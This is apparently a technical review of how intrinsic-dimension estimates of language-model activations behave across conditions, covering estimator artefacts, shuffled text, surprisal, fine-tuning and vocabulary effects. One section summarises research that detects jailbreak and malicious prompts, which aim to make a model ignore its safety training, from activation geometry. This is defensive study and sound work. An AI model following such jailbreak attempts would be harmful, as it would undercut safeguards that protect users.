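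Ansuini and colleagues showed this effect by adding a random amount of brightness to each image in a set of handwritten digits, using the same amount for every pixel in an image. This stretched the cloud of images a long way in one direction, and the estimated ID of the inputs fell from about 13 to about 3. A network trained on the altered images still classified about 98% of new images correctly. Its ID profile rose in the early layers before falling, whereas the same network trained on the original digits showed no initial rise.

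The estimate fell when brightness was added to the images and rose in the early layers, but the true dimension couldn't have done either. The added brightness was an extra independent quantity, so it may have raised the true dimension of the inputs by one but couldn't have lowered it, and the early layers couldn't then have raised it. The estimate changed because brightness, which was useless for the task, dominated the distances between the altered images until the network learned to suppress it and differences in the shapes of the digits mattered again. Ansuini and colleagues suggest that the same process explains the early rise in large image networks, where brightness and contrast vary naturally.

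This is a good reason not to adopt Schulte and Rügamer's minimum test for every purpose. An estimator that never rose from layer to layer would have failed to detect the most important thing this network did to its inputs. But anyone who interprets the estimate this way should give up Mabrok's interpretation of the profile as the dimension of an underlying manifold. The estimate is then a count of directions at a particular scale, and that count depends on the relative size of the variation in each direction.

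### Two conditions at the same layer

The theorem doesn't determine which of two conditions should have the higher dimension at a given layer, so a lower estimate in one condition is consistent with it. If one model processes two sets of prompts, the dimension of each cloud of activations is limited only by the dimension of its own inputs. If two versions of a model process the same prompts, both clouds have the same upper limit, and either could have the higher dimension.

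The digit experiment is more troubling for such comparisons. The original and altered images are, in effect, two conditions measured at the same layer, the input. The estimate was about 13 for the original images and about 3 for the altered ones, although the true dimension of the altered set was at least as high. Despite their much lower estimate, the altered images also differed more from each other on average, because the random brightness was added to all the existing differences.

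The same could happen inside a language model. Suppose the model responds much more strongly to a single feature of its inputs in one condition, while its responses to everything else stay the same. Distances along that direction would grow, so a prompt's nearest neighbours would increasingly be prompts that match it on that feature. The estimated ID could fall, and a researcher might report more stereotyped processing, even though the activations varied as much as before in every other direction and more in this one.

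Comparing different models at the same layer is also difficult because their ID can peak at different layers. OPT's ID peaks later than that of the other four models Cheng and colleagues tested. At layer 10, OPT would not yet have reached its peak, while another model would be in the middle of its own. The difference in ID might then reflect when each model does a certain kind of processing rather than how varied that processing is.

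### Changing the coordinates without changing the network

Activations also depend on an arbitrary choice of coordinates. We can rotate the space in which a model stores its activations and adjust the surrounding weights so that every output stays the same. *Representation Measurements Under Function-Preserving Reparameterizations* uses such rotations as a test, because a number meant to describe what a model computes shouldn't change when only the coordinates do.

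Rotating a network's activations doesn't change their dimension, but it can change the number of dimensions found by parallel analysis, a common counting method. Parallel analysis keeps the leading principal components whose variance is higher than expected if the coordinates were unrelated. It estimates the expected variance by shuffling the values of each coordinate separately. A rotation leaves the variances of the principal components unchanged, but it changes the individual coordinates and therefore the result of the shuffling.

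The study applied 25 rotations, five to each of five small language models, as the models processed passages from three document collections. In the median comparison, the number of components changed for 79% of passages. The changes were usually small, with a median of 2 components from a typical original count of 39. But the study also used the components to decide whether a passage contained the evidence needed to answer a question, and 26% of those decisions changed in the median comparison. Repeating the shuffling without a rotation changed none of 1,200 decisions.

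Rotating the activations does not change the Two-NN estimate, because rotations preserve every distance. The participation ratio and the entropy measure also stay the same. Rescaling each coordinate to the same variance before applying Two-NN would make the estimate depend on the choice of coordinate axes.

Rotating the activations doesn't affect Two-NN's estimate, but other changes that preserve a network's outputs can change it. Many image networks use ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. If we multiply a unit's incoming weights and bias by 100 and divide its outgoing weights by 100, the network computes the same function, but the unit's activations are 100 times larger. They may then dominate the distances between points and lower the estimated ID, just as the added brightness did. The true dimension stays the same because the rescaling is reversible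 and changes distances by at most a factor of 100.

Some language models have a similar weakness. GPT-2, OPT and Pythia use LayerNorm, which subtracts the average of an activation's coordinates from each coordinate before the next part of the model uses the activation. We could therefore change the weights so that each layer adds the same prompt-dependent amount to every coordinate, and LayerNorm would remove this amount before later layers used the activation. The residual stream would then vary widely in a direction that has no effect on the model's behaviour, and the estimated ID could fall. If the added amount varied more in one condition than in another, the change could even reverse which condition has the lower estimate. In these models, subtracting the average of each activation's coordinates before measuring distances removes the problem.

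## How does measured dimension differ between conditions?

Researchers have compared the estimated ID of activations between many pairs of conditions, including ordinary and shuffled text, right and wrong answers, and models before and after fine-tuning. No study seems to call the processing in the lower-ID condition "stereotyped". Perhaps the closest is *Relating Regularization and Generalization through the Intrinsic Dimension of Activations* (2022), which uses the ID of a network's last layer as a proxy for how simple its representation is. The evidence therefore comes from comparisons made for other reasons, and few include a separate measure of how uniformly the model processed its inputs.

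### Shuffled text

The opposite effects of shuffling on last-token clouds and token clouds, mentioned earlier, come mainly from two experiments that used the same estimator, Gride:

| | Cheng and colleagues | Viswanathan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Type of cloud | Last-token | Token |
| Points per cloud | 10,000 prompts of 20 words | 1,024 tokens |
| Number of clouds | 15 for each model | 2,244 |
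| Neighbours used | Chosen at a plateau | 2 and 4 |
| Effect of shuffling | Lower ID in the middle layers | Higher peak |

Cheng and colleagues took their sequences from shuffled versions of three text collections. Shuffling kept the frequency of each word but destroyed grammar and meaning. With these sequences, the intrinsic dimension stayed low in every layer. They plot the difference without stating its size, but the curves for shuffled text varied very little between samples.

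Viswanathan and colleagues shuffled each prompt to different degrees, first rearranging 4 blocks of 256 tokens, then 16 smaller blocks, and so on down to single tokens. In the one prompt they followed through every step, the ID peak grew with the degree of shuffling. Averaged over all 2,244 prompts, the peak was higher for fully shuffled text than for the originals. Two other estimators gave results in the same direction.

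The type of cloud seems to cause the disagreement. Viswanathan and colleagues also built last-token clouds from 20-token passages, one from the middle of each of the same 2,244 prompts. Shuffling these passages lowered the peak, as in Cheng and colleagues' experiment, even though the same model and source texts had given the opposite result for token clouds.

Viswanathan and colleagues explain the token-cloud result by shared meaning. The tokens of a coherent text concern the same subject, so their activations vary in fewer ways, and shuffling breaks this connection. Final tokens from unrelated prompts share little meaning, which would explain why last-token clouds have a higher ID overall, but not why shuffling lowers it. In their appendix, they say that the final tokens of shuffled prompts share even less meaning and therefore have a lower ID, but their explanation for token clouds implies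 that less shared meaning should raise ID.

The last-token result better fits Cheng and colleagues' suggestion that linguistic processing expands the ID. In a coherent sequence, the final activation can carry information about grammar, subject and meaning that the model has assembled from all the words. A shuffled sequence has little such information to assemble, so the final activation may depend mostly on the last few words.

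The lower ID of shuffled sequences is some of the best evidence that the ID of a last-token cloud reflects processing as well as inputs. Shuffled sequences use the same words as ordinary ones with fewer constraints on their order, so they are at least as varied, and less varied inputs can't explain the lower ID. The model may process different shuffled sequences more similarly than it processes different sentences, which would count as more stereotyped processing. Testing this would require a separate measure, such as whether the model's next-word predictions also become more similar.

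Viswanathan and colleagues ran a related test on token clouds by replacing some words with random ones. Replacing 10% of the words raised the average ID, and the increase levelled off at around 40 to 60% replacement. Unlike shuffling, this also changes the vocabulary, and a more diverse vocabulary may raise the ID by itself.

### Surprisal

Shuffled text is also harder to predict. The surprisal of a token is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave that token given the tokens before it. Viswanathan and colleagues averaged surprisal over the tokens in each of their 2,244 prompts and compared it with the ID of the prompt's token cloud. Prompts with higher surprisal had a higher ID in all four models, from the early layers onwards. In OPT, the rank correlation was 0.69 with Two-NN and 0.73 with Gride at a larger scale.

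Results for last-token clouds are again different. Viswanathan and colleagues cite earlier results for OPT in which the correlation between a whole dataset's ID and its surprisal was 0.51 with one estimator but only 0.13 with Two-NN. A comparison across several models and datasets gave a correlation of −0.46, but the evidence for it was weak (p = 0.09).

To explain the link in token clouds, they start from the model's final step. The model multiplies each last-layer activation by a matrix to get one score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by the total. The argument has three links:

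1. The logits are a linear function of the last layer's activations, so the two clouds should have similar IDs. In Llama 3, the logarithms of the two IDs had a correlation of 0.98.
2. A cloud of logits with more dimensions should give probabilities with higher entropy, meaning that the model spreads its predictions over more tokens. Here the correlation was 0.6.
3. Entropy is the surprisal that the model expects on average. Over a long prompt it should come close to the actual surprisal, and it did.

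The middle link carries most of the argument, and Viswanathan and colleagues support it with a simplified case. Suppose that only D tokens are possible and that every way of dividing the probability among them is equally likely. The average entropy is then

1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/D

which is close to ln D − 0.42 when D is large. It is 1.93 for 10 tokens and 2.60 for 20, so entropy grows roughly with the logarithm of the dimension.

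In this simplified case, adding a dimension always adds a possible token, but this is not always true of real logits. Multiplying all of a model's logits by ten makes its predictions much more confident and lowers the entropy, but the Two-NN estimate stays the same because it does not depend on scale. *Unveiling Intrinsic Dimension of Texts* (Pedashenko, Kushnareva and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar point about vocabulary. If an activation lies in a region with many synonyms, the model divides its prediction among them and the entropy is high, whatever the shape of the cloud.

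Pedashenko and colleagues also challenge the correlation itself. They studied token clouds from about 173,000 texts of at least 150 tokens, written by people and by language models. Their main estimator was the persistent homology dimension (PHD), which uses the lengths of connections between points. Its correlation with the model's prediction loss was significant at first but became weak once they divided the loss by text length.

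All of Viswanathan and colleagues' prompts had 1,024 tokens, so length can't have produced their correlation. The two papers' results may differ because of the texts or the estimator. Viswanathan and colleagues drew on a collection with 22 sources, which probably gave them a wide range of surprisal. Pedashenko and colleagues excluded texts with an estimated ID below 2 or above 18, which removes extreme cases that could strengthen a correlation. Even so, anyone comparing token clouds between two conditions should check whether the text in one is easier to predict.

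### Malicious prompts

Viswanathan and colleagues also used the ID of token clouds to detect malicious prompts, such as "jailbreaks" that try to make a model ignore its safety training. They assembled three datasets with prompts of 500 to 1,000 tokens, using sets of 3,000 malicious and 3,000 benign prompts. For each prompt, they estimated the ID at every layer of Llama 3 with Gride and gave the resulting list of numbers to a simple linear classifier. They trained a second classifier on the entropy of predictions read out from each layer, and tested both on shorter prompts too:

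| Dataset | ID, 500–1,000 tokens | ID, 100–200 tokens | Entropy, 500–1,000 tokens | Entropy, 100–200 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 94% | 79% | 96% | 97% |
| Jailbreak | 92% | 60% | 65% | 94% |
| Attack | 90% | 89% | 98% | 96% |

Random guessing would score about 50% on the long prompts, and two language models trained as safety filters, Llama Guard and ShieldGemma, scored 52 to 80%. Intrinsic dimension therefore contains useful information about these datasets, and most of it is available by the middle layers.

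Viswanathan and colleagues attribute the lower accuracy on short prompts to the estimator's random error. This is probably part of the reason, since the standard error of Two-NN is about 8% of the ID for 150 tokens and under 4% for 750. But random error can't easily explain the results on the Jailbreak dataset, where accuracy was only 68% for prompts of 400 to 500 tokens and 92% for those of 500 to 1,000. The error hardly changes between those lengths, so the longer malicious and benign prompts probably also differ in some other way.

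One possible difference is where the prompts come from. The benign prompts in the Attack dataset are samples from the Pile, a general collection of web pages, code, papers and other text. A classifier could do well on this dataset by recognising ordinary documents, without detecting malicious intent. But classifiers trained on the Malicious or Attack datasets also worked fairly well on the others, so they didn't rely entirely on features of one source.

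Viswanathan and colleagues don't report which class has the lower ID, and the accuracy figures don't show it either. The classifier weights each layer separately, so it could treat a higher ID in an early layer and a lower ID in a late layer as signs of the same class. The results therefore neither support nor contradict a claim that models process jailbreaks in a more stereotyped way.

### Machine-written text

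Tulchinskii, Kuznetsov and colleagues (2023) found in *Intrinsic Dimension Estimation for Robust Detection of AI-Generated Texts* that text written by language models had a lower ID than text written by people. They built a token cloud from each text of about 300 tokens, using the activations of RoBERTa, a language model that processes a whole text at once. Human-written text had an average ID of about 9 in several languages and about 7 in Chinese. The average ID of machine-written text was about 1.5 lower in each language.

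They estimated the ID with PHD because they found it more tolerant of noise and small samples than Two-NN. The method links all the points of a cloud with the shortest possible network of straight lines. In a d-dimensional cloud of n points, the total length of this network grows roughly in proportion to n^((d − 1)/d). The algorithm measures the length E for subsets of different sizes, plots ln E against ln n, and fits a line with slope κ. The estimate is then

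d̂ = 1/(1 − κ)

On a plane, κ is 1/2. For an ID of 9 it is 0.889, and for 7.5 it is 0.867, so human and machine text differ only slightly in slope. An earlier version of the algorithm gave results that varied by up to 35% between runs on clouds this small, and Tulchinskii and colleagues modified it to make it more stable.

Among human-written texts of one type, the standard deviation of the intrinsic dimension (ID) was 1.0 to 1.3. If machine-written texts vary by a similar amount, a randomly chosen human text would have a higher ID than a randomly chosen machine text about four times in five.

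Later tests weakened the finding. *Counter Turing Test (CT²)* (2024) found an ID of only 6 to 7 for Hindi texts, lower than the typical value for machine-written English. Pedashenko and colleagues used activations from a newer model, Gemma 2, and found average IDs from about 7.5 for scientific writing to 10.5 for fiction and opinion. That difference is twice the original gap between human and machine writing. They also cite later work showing that the human-machine gap is smaller for text from newer models. Of the four estimators they compared, Two-NN agreed least with the others, so it might not reproduce the original result exactly.

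Tulchinskii and colleagues found the original gap by passing both kinds of text through RoBERTa and measuring RoBERTa's activations. Because the same network processed both, the lower ID suggests that machine-written text was more uniform in some respect, such as its choice of words. It doesn't directly show that the models that wrote the text had more stereotyped internal processing. To study that, researchers would have to record activations as those models generate text.

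### Right and wrong answers

Yin, Srinivasa and Chang (2024), in *Characterizing Truthfulness in Large Language Model Generations with Local Intrinsic Dimension*, recorded the activations of the models that produced the text. Two Llama 2 models answered 2,000 questions from each of four datasets. For each dataset, they treated the answers' last-token activations at a middle layer as a point cloud and estimated the local intrinsic dimension at each point, using the Levina-Bickel estimator with 500 neighbours.

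Untruthful answers tended to have a higher local ID. The AUROC, the probability that a random untruthful answer scores higher than a random truthful one, averaged 0.746 across the four datasets for the smaller model and 0.764 for the larger. The best competing method, which samples ten answers and measures how much their meanings vary, reached 0.694 and 0.736. This advantage mostly disappeared when the prompt included five worked examples.

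Yin and colleagues suggest that a false answer combines a prompt from the distribution of human text with a continuation from the model's more complex distribution. In support, they found that human-written answers had a lower ID than untruthful model answers at every position. They counted an answer as truthful if its wording overlapped enough with a reference answer, so they may have counted some correct answers with unusual wording as untruthful.

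Unusual answers could also get a higher local ID without being more complex. A neighbourhood of 500 points covers a quarter of a 2,000-point cloud, so an answer in a sparse region at the cloud's edge would get too high an estimate, as a point in the tail of a Gaussian would. Yin and colleagues also used a version of the estimator that corrects for uneven density, and it separated the answers slightly better than the plain version. This suggests that density isn't the whole explanation, though the correction may not work well over such large neighbourhoods.

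This result is also hard to apply to stereotyped processing because truthful and untruthful answers were in the same cloud. The neighbours of an untruthful answer could include many truthful ones, so its local ID doesn't measure how much untruthful answers vary among themselves. Estimating ID separately for each group, with equal numbers of answers, would be a better test.

No one seems to have published a replication in language models, but a study of image generators found a similar effect. Diffusion models create an image by gradually removing noise from a random starting point. *Local Intrinsic Dimension Unveils Hallucinations in Diffusion Models* (2026) estimates local ID from the model's error in removing a small amount of noise, without using neighbours. Hallucinated images had a higher local ID than correct ones, but how well the estimate separated the two groups depended heavily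 on the amount of noise.

*Latent Thinking Optimization* (Du, Dong and Ning, 2025) found a difference in the opposite direction in Huginn-3.5B, a language model that reasons by updating an internal state 32 times instead of writing out its steps. On grade-school math and Python programming problems, internal states that led to correct answers had a higher ID than those that led to incorrect ones. The difference was small at first and became clearer in later updates.

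Du and colleagues also looked at how consistent the reasoning was. They ran the model 100 times on each problem from different random starting states and plotted the paths of its internal states. Successful attempts formed relatively compact groups and tended to converge on similar paths, while unsuccessful ones were more scattered. The successful attempts therefore looked more stereotyped, but they had a higher ID than the unsuccessful ones. Their effective rank, a linear measure of dimension, was lower.

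The plots and the ID estimates in Du and colleagues' study describe different sets of activations, so their result is not a clean counterexample. Each plot shows repeated attempts at one problem, while the ID estimates draw on all the problems in a dataset. Correct answers probably came more often from easy problems, so the correct and incorrect groups may also differ in their inputs. And because ID does not depend on the size of a cloud, a compact group of paths can have a high ID. Still, the study shows that a researcher who relied on ID alone could call the less consistent attempts the more stereotyped ones.

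### Worked examples and fine-tuning

A model can learn a task from a few worked examples in its prompt, which is called few-shot learning, or through fine-tuning, which changes its weights. *The representation landscape of few-shot learning and fine-tuning in large language models* (2024) compares the activations the two methods produce.

A difference in ID between the methods would be hard to attribute to processing, because the inputs differ too. A large part of the text never varies if every few-shot prompt starts with the same examples, while examples that change from question to question add variation unrelated to the question. Giving the fine-tuned model the same few-shot prompts would control for this, since only the weights would then differ.

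Ruppik and colleagues (2025), in *Less is More*, used a design of this kind to study fine-tuning, passing the same texts through a model before and after training. Their clouds were neither last-token clouds nor token clouds from single prompts, because they pooled tokens from many texts. For each cloud, they:

1. sampled 7,000 sequences from a dataset and computed the last-layer activation of every token;
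2. removed duplicates and kept 60,000 tokens at random;
3. found the 128 nearest neighbours of each token;
4. applied Two-NN to each of these neighbourhoods separately and averaged the results.

RoBERTa was fine-tuned on 10,000 examples from MultiWOZ, a collection of conversations about tasks such as booking hotels. The average local intrinsic dimension then fell by 1.19 standard deviations, measured across tokens, on MultiWOZ conversations that the model had not trained on. The difference was only 0.08 standard deviations on Reddit comments and 0.10 on Wikipedia articles.

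The unrelated texts are a good control because the results on them make it unlikely that fine-tuning lowered the estimate through some general change to the activations, such as a single direction coming to dominate all distances. The control was less clear when Ruppik and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 on Wikipedia, since its estimates fell on Wikipedia but rose on MultiWOZ and Reddit.

Ruppik and colleagues interpret the fall in ID as a sign that the model has specialised in the new data. In an emotion-recognition task, for example, the average ID fell from 9.94 to about 7.25 after one pass through the training data, then rose to about 8 as the model began to overfit. A specialised model may process conversations about hotels more uniformly, but the researchers compared the ID with accuracy and prediction loss, not with any measure of uniformity.

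Before fine-tuning, the middle half of their local estimates for MultiWOZ tokens ran from about 5.5 to 8, a width of about 2.5. If every neighbourhood had an ID of 7, random error with 128 points would give the middle half a width of only about 0.8. The local ID therefore seems to differ between tokens, and a fall in the average could come from only some kinds of token.

### Grokking

In grokking, a network memorises its training examples and only much later learns to handle new ones. Ruppik and colleagues trained a small two-layer network to add numbers modulo 197 (keeping only the remainder after dividing the sum by 197). They varied the training set from 10% to 50% of all possible sums, and estimated local ID from up to 3,000 tokens with neighbourhoods of 64.

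In every run, the network soon got almost all of its training examples right and the average local ID rose. In runs where the network later generalised, the ID then dropped at about the same time as accuracy on new sums began to improve. With only 10% or 15% of the sums in the training set, the network didn't generalise during the period studied, and the ID stayed roughly flat after its initial rise.

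A link between measured dimension and uniform processing is plausible here. For example, 155 + 88 and 160 + 83 both equal 243, which leaves a remainder of 46 when divided by 197. A network that has memorised its examples may represent these two sums quite differently, while one that has learned the rule can process them in the same way. Accuracy on new sums is independent evidence that the network has learned something general, although it doesn't show which method the network uses.

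But Two-NN wouldn't necessarily detect this kind of uniformity. If all sums with the same answer gave nearly the same activation, an activation's two nearest neighbours would often come from other sums with that answer. The estimate would then depend on the small differences between these activations, which could vary in many directions. To interpret the drop, we would also need to know how close together the activations for sums with the same answer had moved.

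Pretraining a full-sized language model instead raises the ID of last-token clouds. Cheng and colleagues found that Pythia's ID rose in every layer during training, including at the peak described earlier. Learning can therefore raise or lower the ID, depending on the stage of training and which cloud is measured.

### Collapse in regression networks

The closest thing to a demonstration that low ID limits what a network can do comes from regression, where a network predicts several continuous numbers. In *Geometric Analysis of Neural Regression Collapse via Intrinsic Dimension*, Dong, Adhikari and colleagues (2025) trained networks to imitate the movements of simulated robots. They used Two-NN to compare the ID of the last layer's activations with the ID of the target outputs, such as the forces to apply at each joint.

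They also measured collapse with a linear metric. For a task with n outputs, they found the n leading principal components of the last layer's activations. They then subtracted the average activation from each activation, scaled the result to length 1, and computed the squared length of the part that lay outside those components. An average near zero means that the activations have collapsed into an n-dimensional flat space. Stronger weight decay, which penalises large weights during training, made collapse more likely.

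Collapsed networks typically had a lower ID than their targets and made larger errors on new data. For one simulated robot with six outputs, the targets had an ID of 5.27, but the last layer of one collapsed network had an ID of 3.6. Two other estimators supported these conclusions. The dimensions in the robot tasks were mostly below 10, where Two-NN is fairly accurate.

The network's outputs are a linear function of its last-layer activations, and a linear function can't increase dimension. If the activations have 3.6 dimensions, the outputs have at most 3.6, so they can't reproduce all the variation in targets that have 5.27 dimensions. The network can only respond in fewer independent ways than the task requires, which is close to the definition of stereotyped processing.

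This argument depends on knowing the ID of the correct outputs and measuring the layer just before them. In a middle layer of a language model, there is no such standard for how much the activations should vary. Even in regression, networks with lower ID tended to generalise better when training data were scarce or noisy, provided their ID was at least as high as that of the targets. The meaning of a difference between 12 and 15 would therefore depend on the task. Both would be high enough if the task needed 5 dimensions, but 12 would be too low if it needed 14.

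### Changes after pretraining

After pretraining a language model, developers usually adapt it in several more stages, called post-training, to make it follow instructions, refuse dangerous requests or reason better. Studies disagree about whether post-training raises or lowers the measured dimension, partly because they measure different things.

Yin and colleagues found that the ID of a model's activations tended to rise during instruction tuning and correlated with how well the model generalised. This suggests that training a model to respond in a consistent, helpful style does not always lower the ID.

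Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Collapse in Sequential Post-Training of Large Language Models*, found a decline in effective rank. They computed the entropy S of the variance shares, as described earlier, and divided e^S by the number of coordinates. A value of 0.74 means that the variance is as widely spread as if it were equal in 74% of all directions and zero in the rest. They also measured anisotropy, the average similarity in direction between activations. All the checkpoints processed the same 12,000 texts, so a change in the inputs can't explain the results:

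| Stage completed | Effective rank | Anisotropy | Score on target task | Score after training on a new task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.74 | 0.08 | 54.2 | 71.0 |
| General instructions | 0.71 | 0.10 | 62.8 | 69.4 |
| Mathematics | 0.66 | 0.13 | 67.5 | 66.8 |
| Code | 0.63 | 0.15 | 66.9 | 64.9 |
| Safety | 0.58 | 0.19 | 70.1 | 60.7 |

The model generally did better on the tasks it had trained for but became harder to teach something new with a fixed amount of further training. Liu and colleagues describe the resulting activations as more homogeneous. They also found that safety training produced strong directions associated with response templates and made the model's predictions more confident. Templates are close to what most people would call stereotyped behaviour, but confident predictions can still differ from prompt to prompt.

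These figures come from one sequence of stages in one family of models and have no error bars. They also describe only linear dimension, which can fall a long way before the Two-NN estimate changes.

Kim (2026), in *Measuring Layer-wise Intrinsic Dimensionality of FFNs in LLMs via PCA*, found that a linear measure of dimension barely changed in post-training. Kim recorded about 100,000 token activations from inside each layer's MLP, then counted the principal components needed to reconstruct that layer's activations with an average cosine similarity of 0.99 (1 would mean that the directions matched exactly). Dividing this count by the layer's width gives a relative dimension. Despite the paper's title, this linear measure is not an ID in the sense used here.

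The standard deviation of relative dimension across layers changed by at most 10% in the post-trained models that Kim tested. It measures how much relative dimension varies between layers, not how high it is, so it would not change if post-training lowered the relative dimension of every layer by 0.1. Kim saw a shift of this kind in one model when switching from English to Chinese text, which raised the average relative dimension by 0.064 and left the profile across layers almost unchanged.

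The exception was a version of Llama 3.1 trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, a stronger reasoning model. Its standard deviation was 26% lower than that of the original Llama model, so its layers had become more alike in relative dimension. This doesn't show whether the dimension of any layer had fallen.

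## Can the choice of inputs alone change the estimate?

The words that a set of inputs ends in can change the estimated ID, and can even reverse which of two conditions has the higher value. Osman and colleagues compared nouns with prepositions in Qwen3-8B, a 36-layer language model, using 10,000 samples of each. Nouns had a substantially higher ID in nearly every layer, but the noun sample contained over 2,600 different words and the preposition sample only about 43. When the researchers used 25 words from each class, with 400 samples of each word, prepositions had the higher ID.

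### Eleven vocabularies

Osman and colleagues then varied the number of distinct final words directly. They built eleven datasets of 10,000 samples each from Wikipedia articles. Each sample was four consecutive sentences, cut off after a noun in the fourth so that the model processed the noun last. One dataset used a single noun 10,000 times, another used 25 nouns 400 times each, and so on up to 10,000 nouns used once each. The text before the noun differed from sample to sample in every dataset.

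They estimated the ID at each layer with Gride, at six scales from k = 16 to k = 512. Here k is the rank of the farther neighbour (earlier it was the rank of the closer one). Gride compares the distances to neighbours k/2 and k, so Two-NN is Gride with k = 2.

At every scale, the datasets fell into two groups. Those with few nouns had a low ID, and those with many had a high one. Adding nouns lowered the ID within the low-ID group, but within the high-ID group it raised the ID until it levelled off.

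### Local and global regimes

The explanation assumes that a model's activations for one word in different contexts are closer to each other than to its activations for other words. Suppose a dataset has N samples of n nouns, so each noun has m = N/n samples. A point then has m − 1 others that share its noun, and these are its nearest neighbours. What Gride measures depends on how k compares with m:

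- If k is less than m, both neighbours share the point's noun. The estimate describes how the activation for one noun varies with context, which Osman and colleagues call the local regime.
- If k/2 is at least m, both neighbours belong to other nouns. The estimate describes how the model spreads out its vocabulary, which they call the global regime.
- In between, the closer neighbour shares the noun and the farther one doesn't, so the estimate mixes the two.

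The local regime ends when k = m. Since m = N/n, this happens at

n = N/k

and the estimate becomes fully global at twice that number of nouns. With 10,000 samples and k = 128, the switch begins at about 78 nouns and ends at about 156:

| Nouns | Samples of each | k/m at k = 128 | Regime |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 400 | 0.32 | Local |
| 50 | 200 | 0.64 | Local |
| 100 | 100 | 1.28 | Mixed |
| 250 | 40 | 3.2 | Global |
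| 2,500 | 4 | 32 | Global |

The researchers used k = 128 for nouns and prepositions too. The first comparison averaged about 4 samples per noun but over 230 per preposition. The noun estimate was therefore global and the preposition estimate mostly local, so the two numbers measured different things. With 25 words in each class, both estimates were local. The reversed result suggests that a preposition's activation varies with context in more directions than a noun's does, but it doesn't show which class the model spreads out more widely.

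The formula predicted the results well, with no adjustable parameters. When Osman and colleagues plotted the ID against k/m, the curves for all six scales nearly coincided and rose where the formula predicted, though less closely in the final layer. The switch also came at the predicted point in Llama 3, Mistral, DeepSeek and four sizes of Pythia. The same pattern appeared with the Levina-Bickel estimator, and with a mixture of nouns, verbs, adjectives and other words. All the text was from English Wikipedia, and the largest model had 12 billion parameters.

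It's less clear why the ID falls as nouns are added within the local regime. The researchers conjecture that more samples of a noun reveal more of the directions in which context can move its activation. The edge effects described earlier would produce the same pattern. With 50 nouns, 128 neighbours make up most of a 200-point cluster and reach its edges, but with one noun they make up just over 1% of the single cluster.

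In the global regime, a larger vocabulary probably adds independent directions. The ID levels off because almost all the neighbours already come from other words. At k = 512, that share is at least 99.4% with 2,500 nouns and 99.8% with 5,000, and the two ID curves are almost identical.

### Checking which neighbours the estimator uses

To test the assumption about clusters, Osman and colleagues calculated the proportion of each point's m − 1 nearest neighbours that shared its noun. This same-word fraction is 1 if every noun forms a separate cluster, and about 1/n if activations don't cluster by word. It was close to 1 in the early and middle layers, but fell to between 0.2 and 0.4 in the final layers for the datasets with the most nouns. That is still far above chance, but an estimate that counts as local under the formula can include many neighbours from other words in late layers.

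This loosening of the clusters can create misleading features in an ID profile. The dataset at the switch between regimes had a second, sharper ID peak in the late layers, which the researchers attribute to the switch. This is probably because a tight cluster puts the farther neighbour much further away than the closer one, which makes the ratio large and the estimate low. As the clusters loosen, the two distances become more similar and the estimate rises. The broader peak in the middle layers appeared in both regimes, so it's less likely to be an artefact of vocabulary.

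### Applying the rule to Two-NN

The smallest scale in the study was 16, so applying the formula to Two-NN is an extrapolation. With k = 2, the switch comes at n = N/2. Two-NN should stay inside same-word clusters as long as each word has more than two samples, and become global only when no word repeats. It would be local on nine of the eleven datasets. Facco and colleagues chose a very small neighbourhood, so for language models a few repetitions of a word can determine what Two-NN measures.

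Ordinary text would usually produce a mix of the two regimes. About one English word in twenty is "the", so 10,000 passages cut off at random would include roughly 500 that end in it, along with many whose final word no other passage shares. Changing the sample size would change the mix. With 500 equally common final words, 10,000 passages contain 20 examples of each, but a random subset of 500 contains only about one of each. If an estimate changes as a researcher thins the sample, the cause may therefore be a shift from one regime to the other.

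The rule also complicates the link between low ID and stereotyped processing. Suppose a model ends its answers with 50 different words in one condition and 500 in another, and a researcher measures the activations at the final word of 10,000 answers from each. Most people would call the first condition more stereotyped. But Two-NN would be local in both conditions, so fewer words should mean a higher ID if the pattern at larger scales continues. Gride at k = 128 would be local in the first condition and global in the second, so the first would probably have the lower ID.

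Some of the comparisons described earlier avoid this problem. *Less is More* measured the same tokens before and after fine-tuning, so the vocabulary stayed constant, although fine-tuning could still have changed how tightly the activations cluster by word. Cheng and colleagues kept the frequency of every word when they shuffled their sequences, so the original and shuffled versions probably ended in a similar range of words.

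Other comparisons are more vulnerable to this problem. In *The Changing Geometry of Grammar*, Vallisa, Ravenda and colleagues (2026) estimated ID for different parts of speech within single documents of 1,000 to 1,500 words, and do not report matching them for vocabulary size. They found that the ID of function words, such as "the" and "of", rises earlier through the layers and falls sooner than that of content words, such as nouns and verbs. They interpret this as the model working out grammatical relations. But "the" might appear 60 times in such a document, while most nouns appear only a few times. In early layers, the nearest neighbours of "the" may therefore be other copies of "the", and part of the pattern could arise because these clusters gradually spread out.

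Vallisa and colleagues also trained a classifier on geometric features alone. It distinguished function words from content words with 88% accuracy, compared with 59% when they shuffled the features. They conclude that the geometry encodes grammatical role regardless of the word. However, any measure that depends on how often a word recurs would also help separate the two groups. Repeating the test with equally frequent words would show how much of the accuracy remains.

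### Templates and near-duplicates

Prompts built from a template can form clusters in the same way, because they share most of their wording. If a researcher writes 1,000 questions and makes five versions of each by changing a name, a prompt's two nearest neighbours will probably be other versions of the same question. Two-NN would then mainly measure how the activations vary with the name, rather than how they vary between questions.

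Lee and colleagues' grammar, described earlier, shows how much a template can matter. Its main version produces 17-word sentences with 50 options in each variable slot. Tying slots together to leave 3 free choices instead of 12 lowered the ID by about 25. The model, the sentence length and the frequency of each word stayed the same. Both versions also had 50 final words, with about 200 sentences ending in each, so the vocabulary of final words can't explain the drop. The drop is also much larger than the nine free choices removed, so the ID isn't simply a count of the template's free choices.

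Tying the slots also changes which sentences Two-NN compares. Three free choices allow only 125,000 possible sentences. In a random sample of 10,000, each sentence has about 12 others that differ from it in one choice, and about 8% have an exact copy. With 12 free choices, hardly any two sentences in the sample share even half their chosen words.

Shuffling these sentences also changes which words they end with, a confound that Cheng and colleagues' experiment largely avoids. The original sentences always end with a job, such as "surgeon". After shuffling, they can end with any of roughly 600 words, and nearly a fifth end with "the". Most final words then have only about a dozen samples each instead of 200, which should lower the ID in the local regime. This may account for part of the sharp fall that Lee and colleagues attribute to the loss of meaning.

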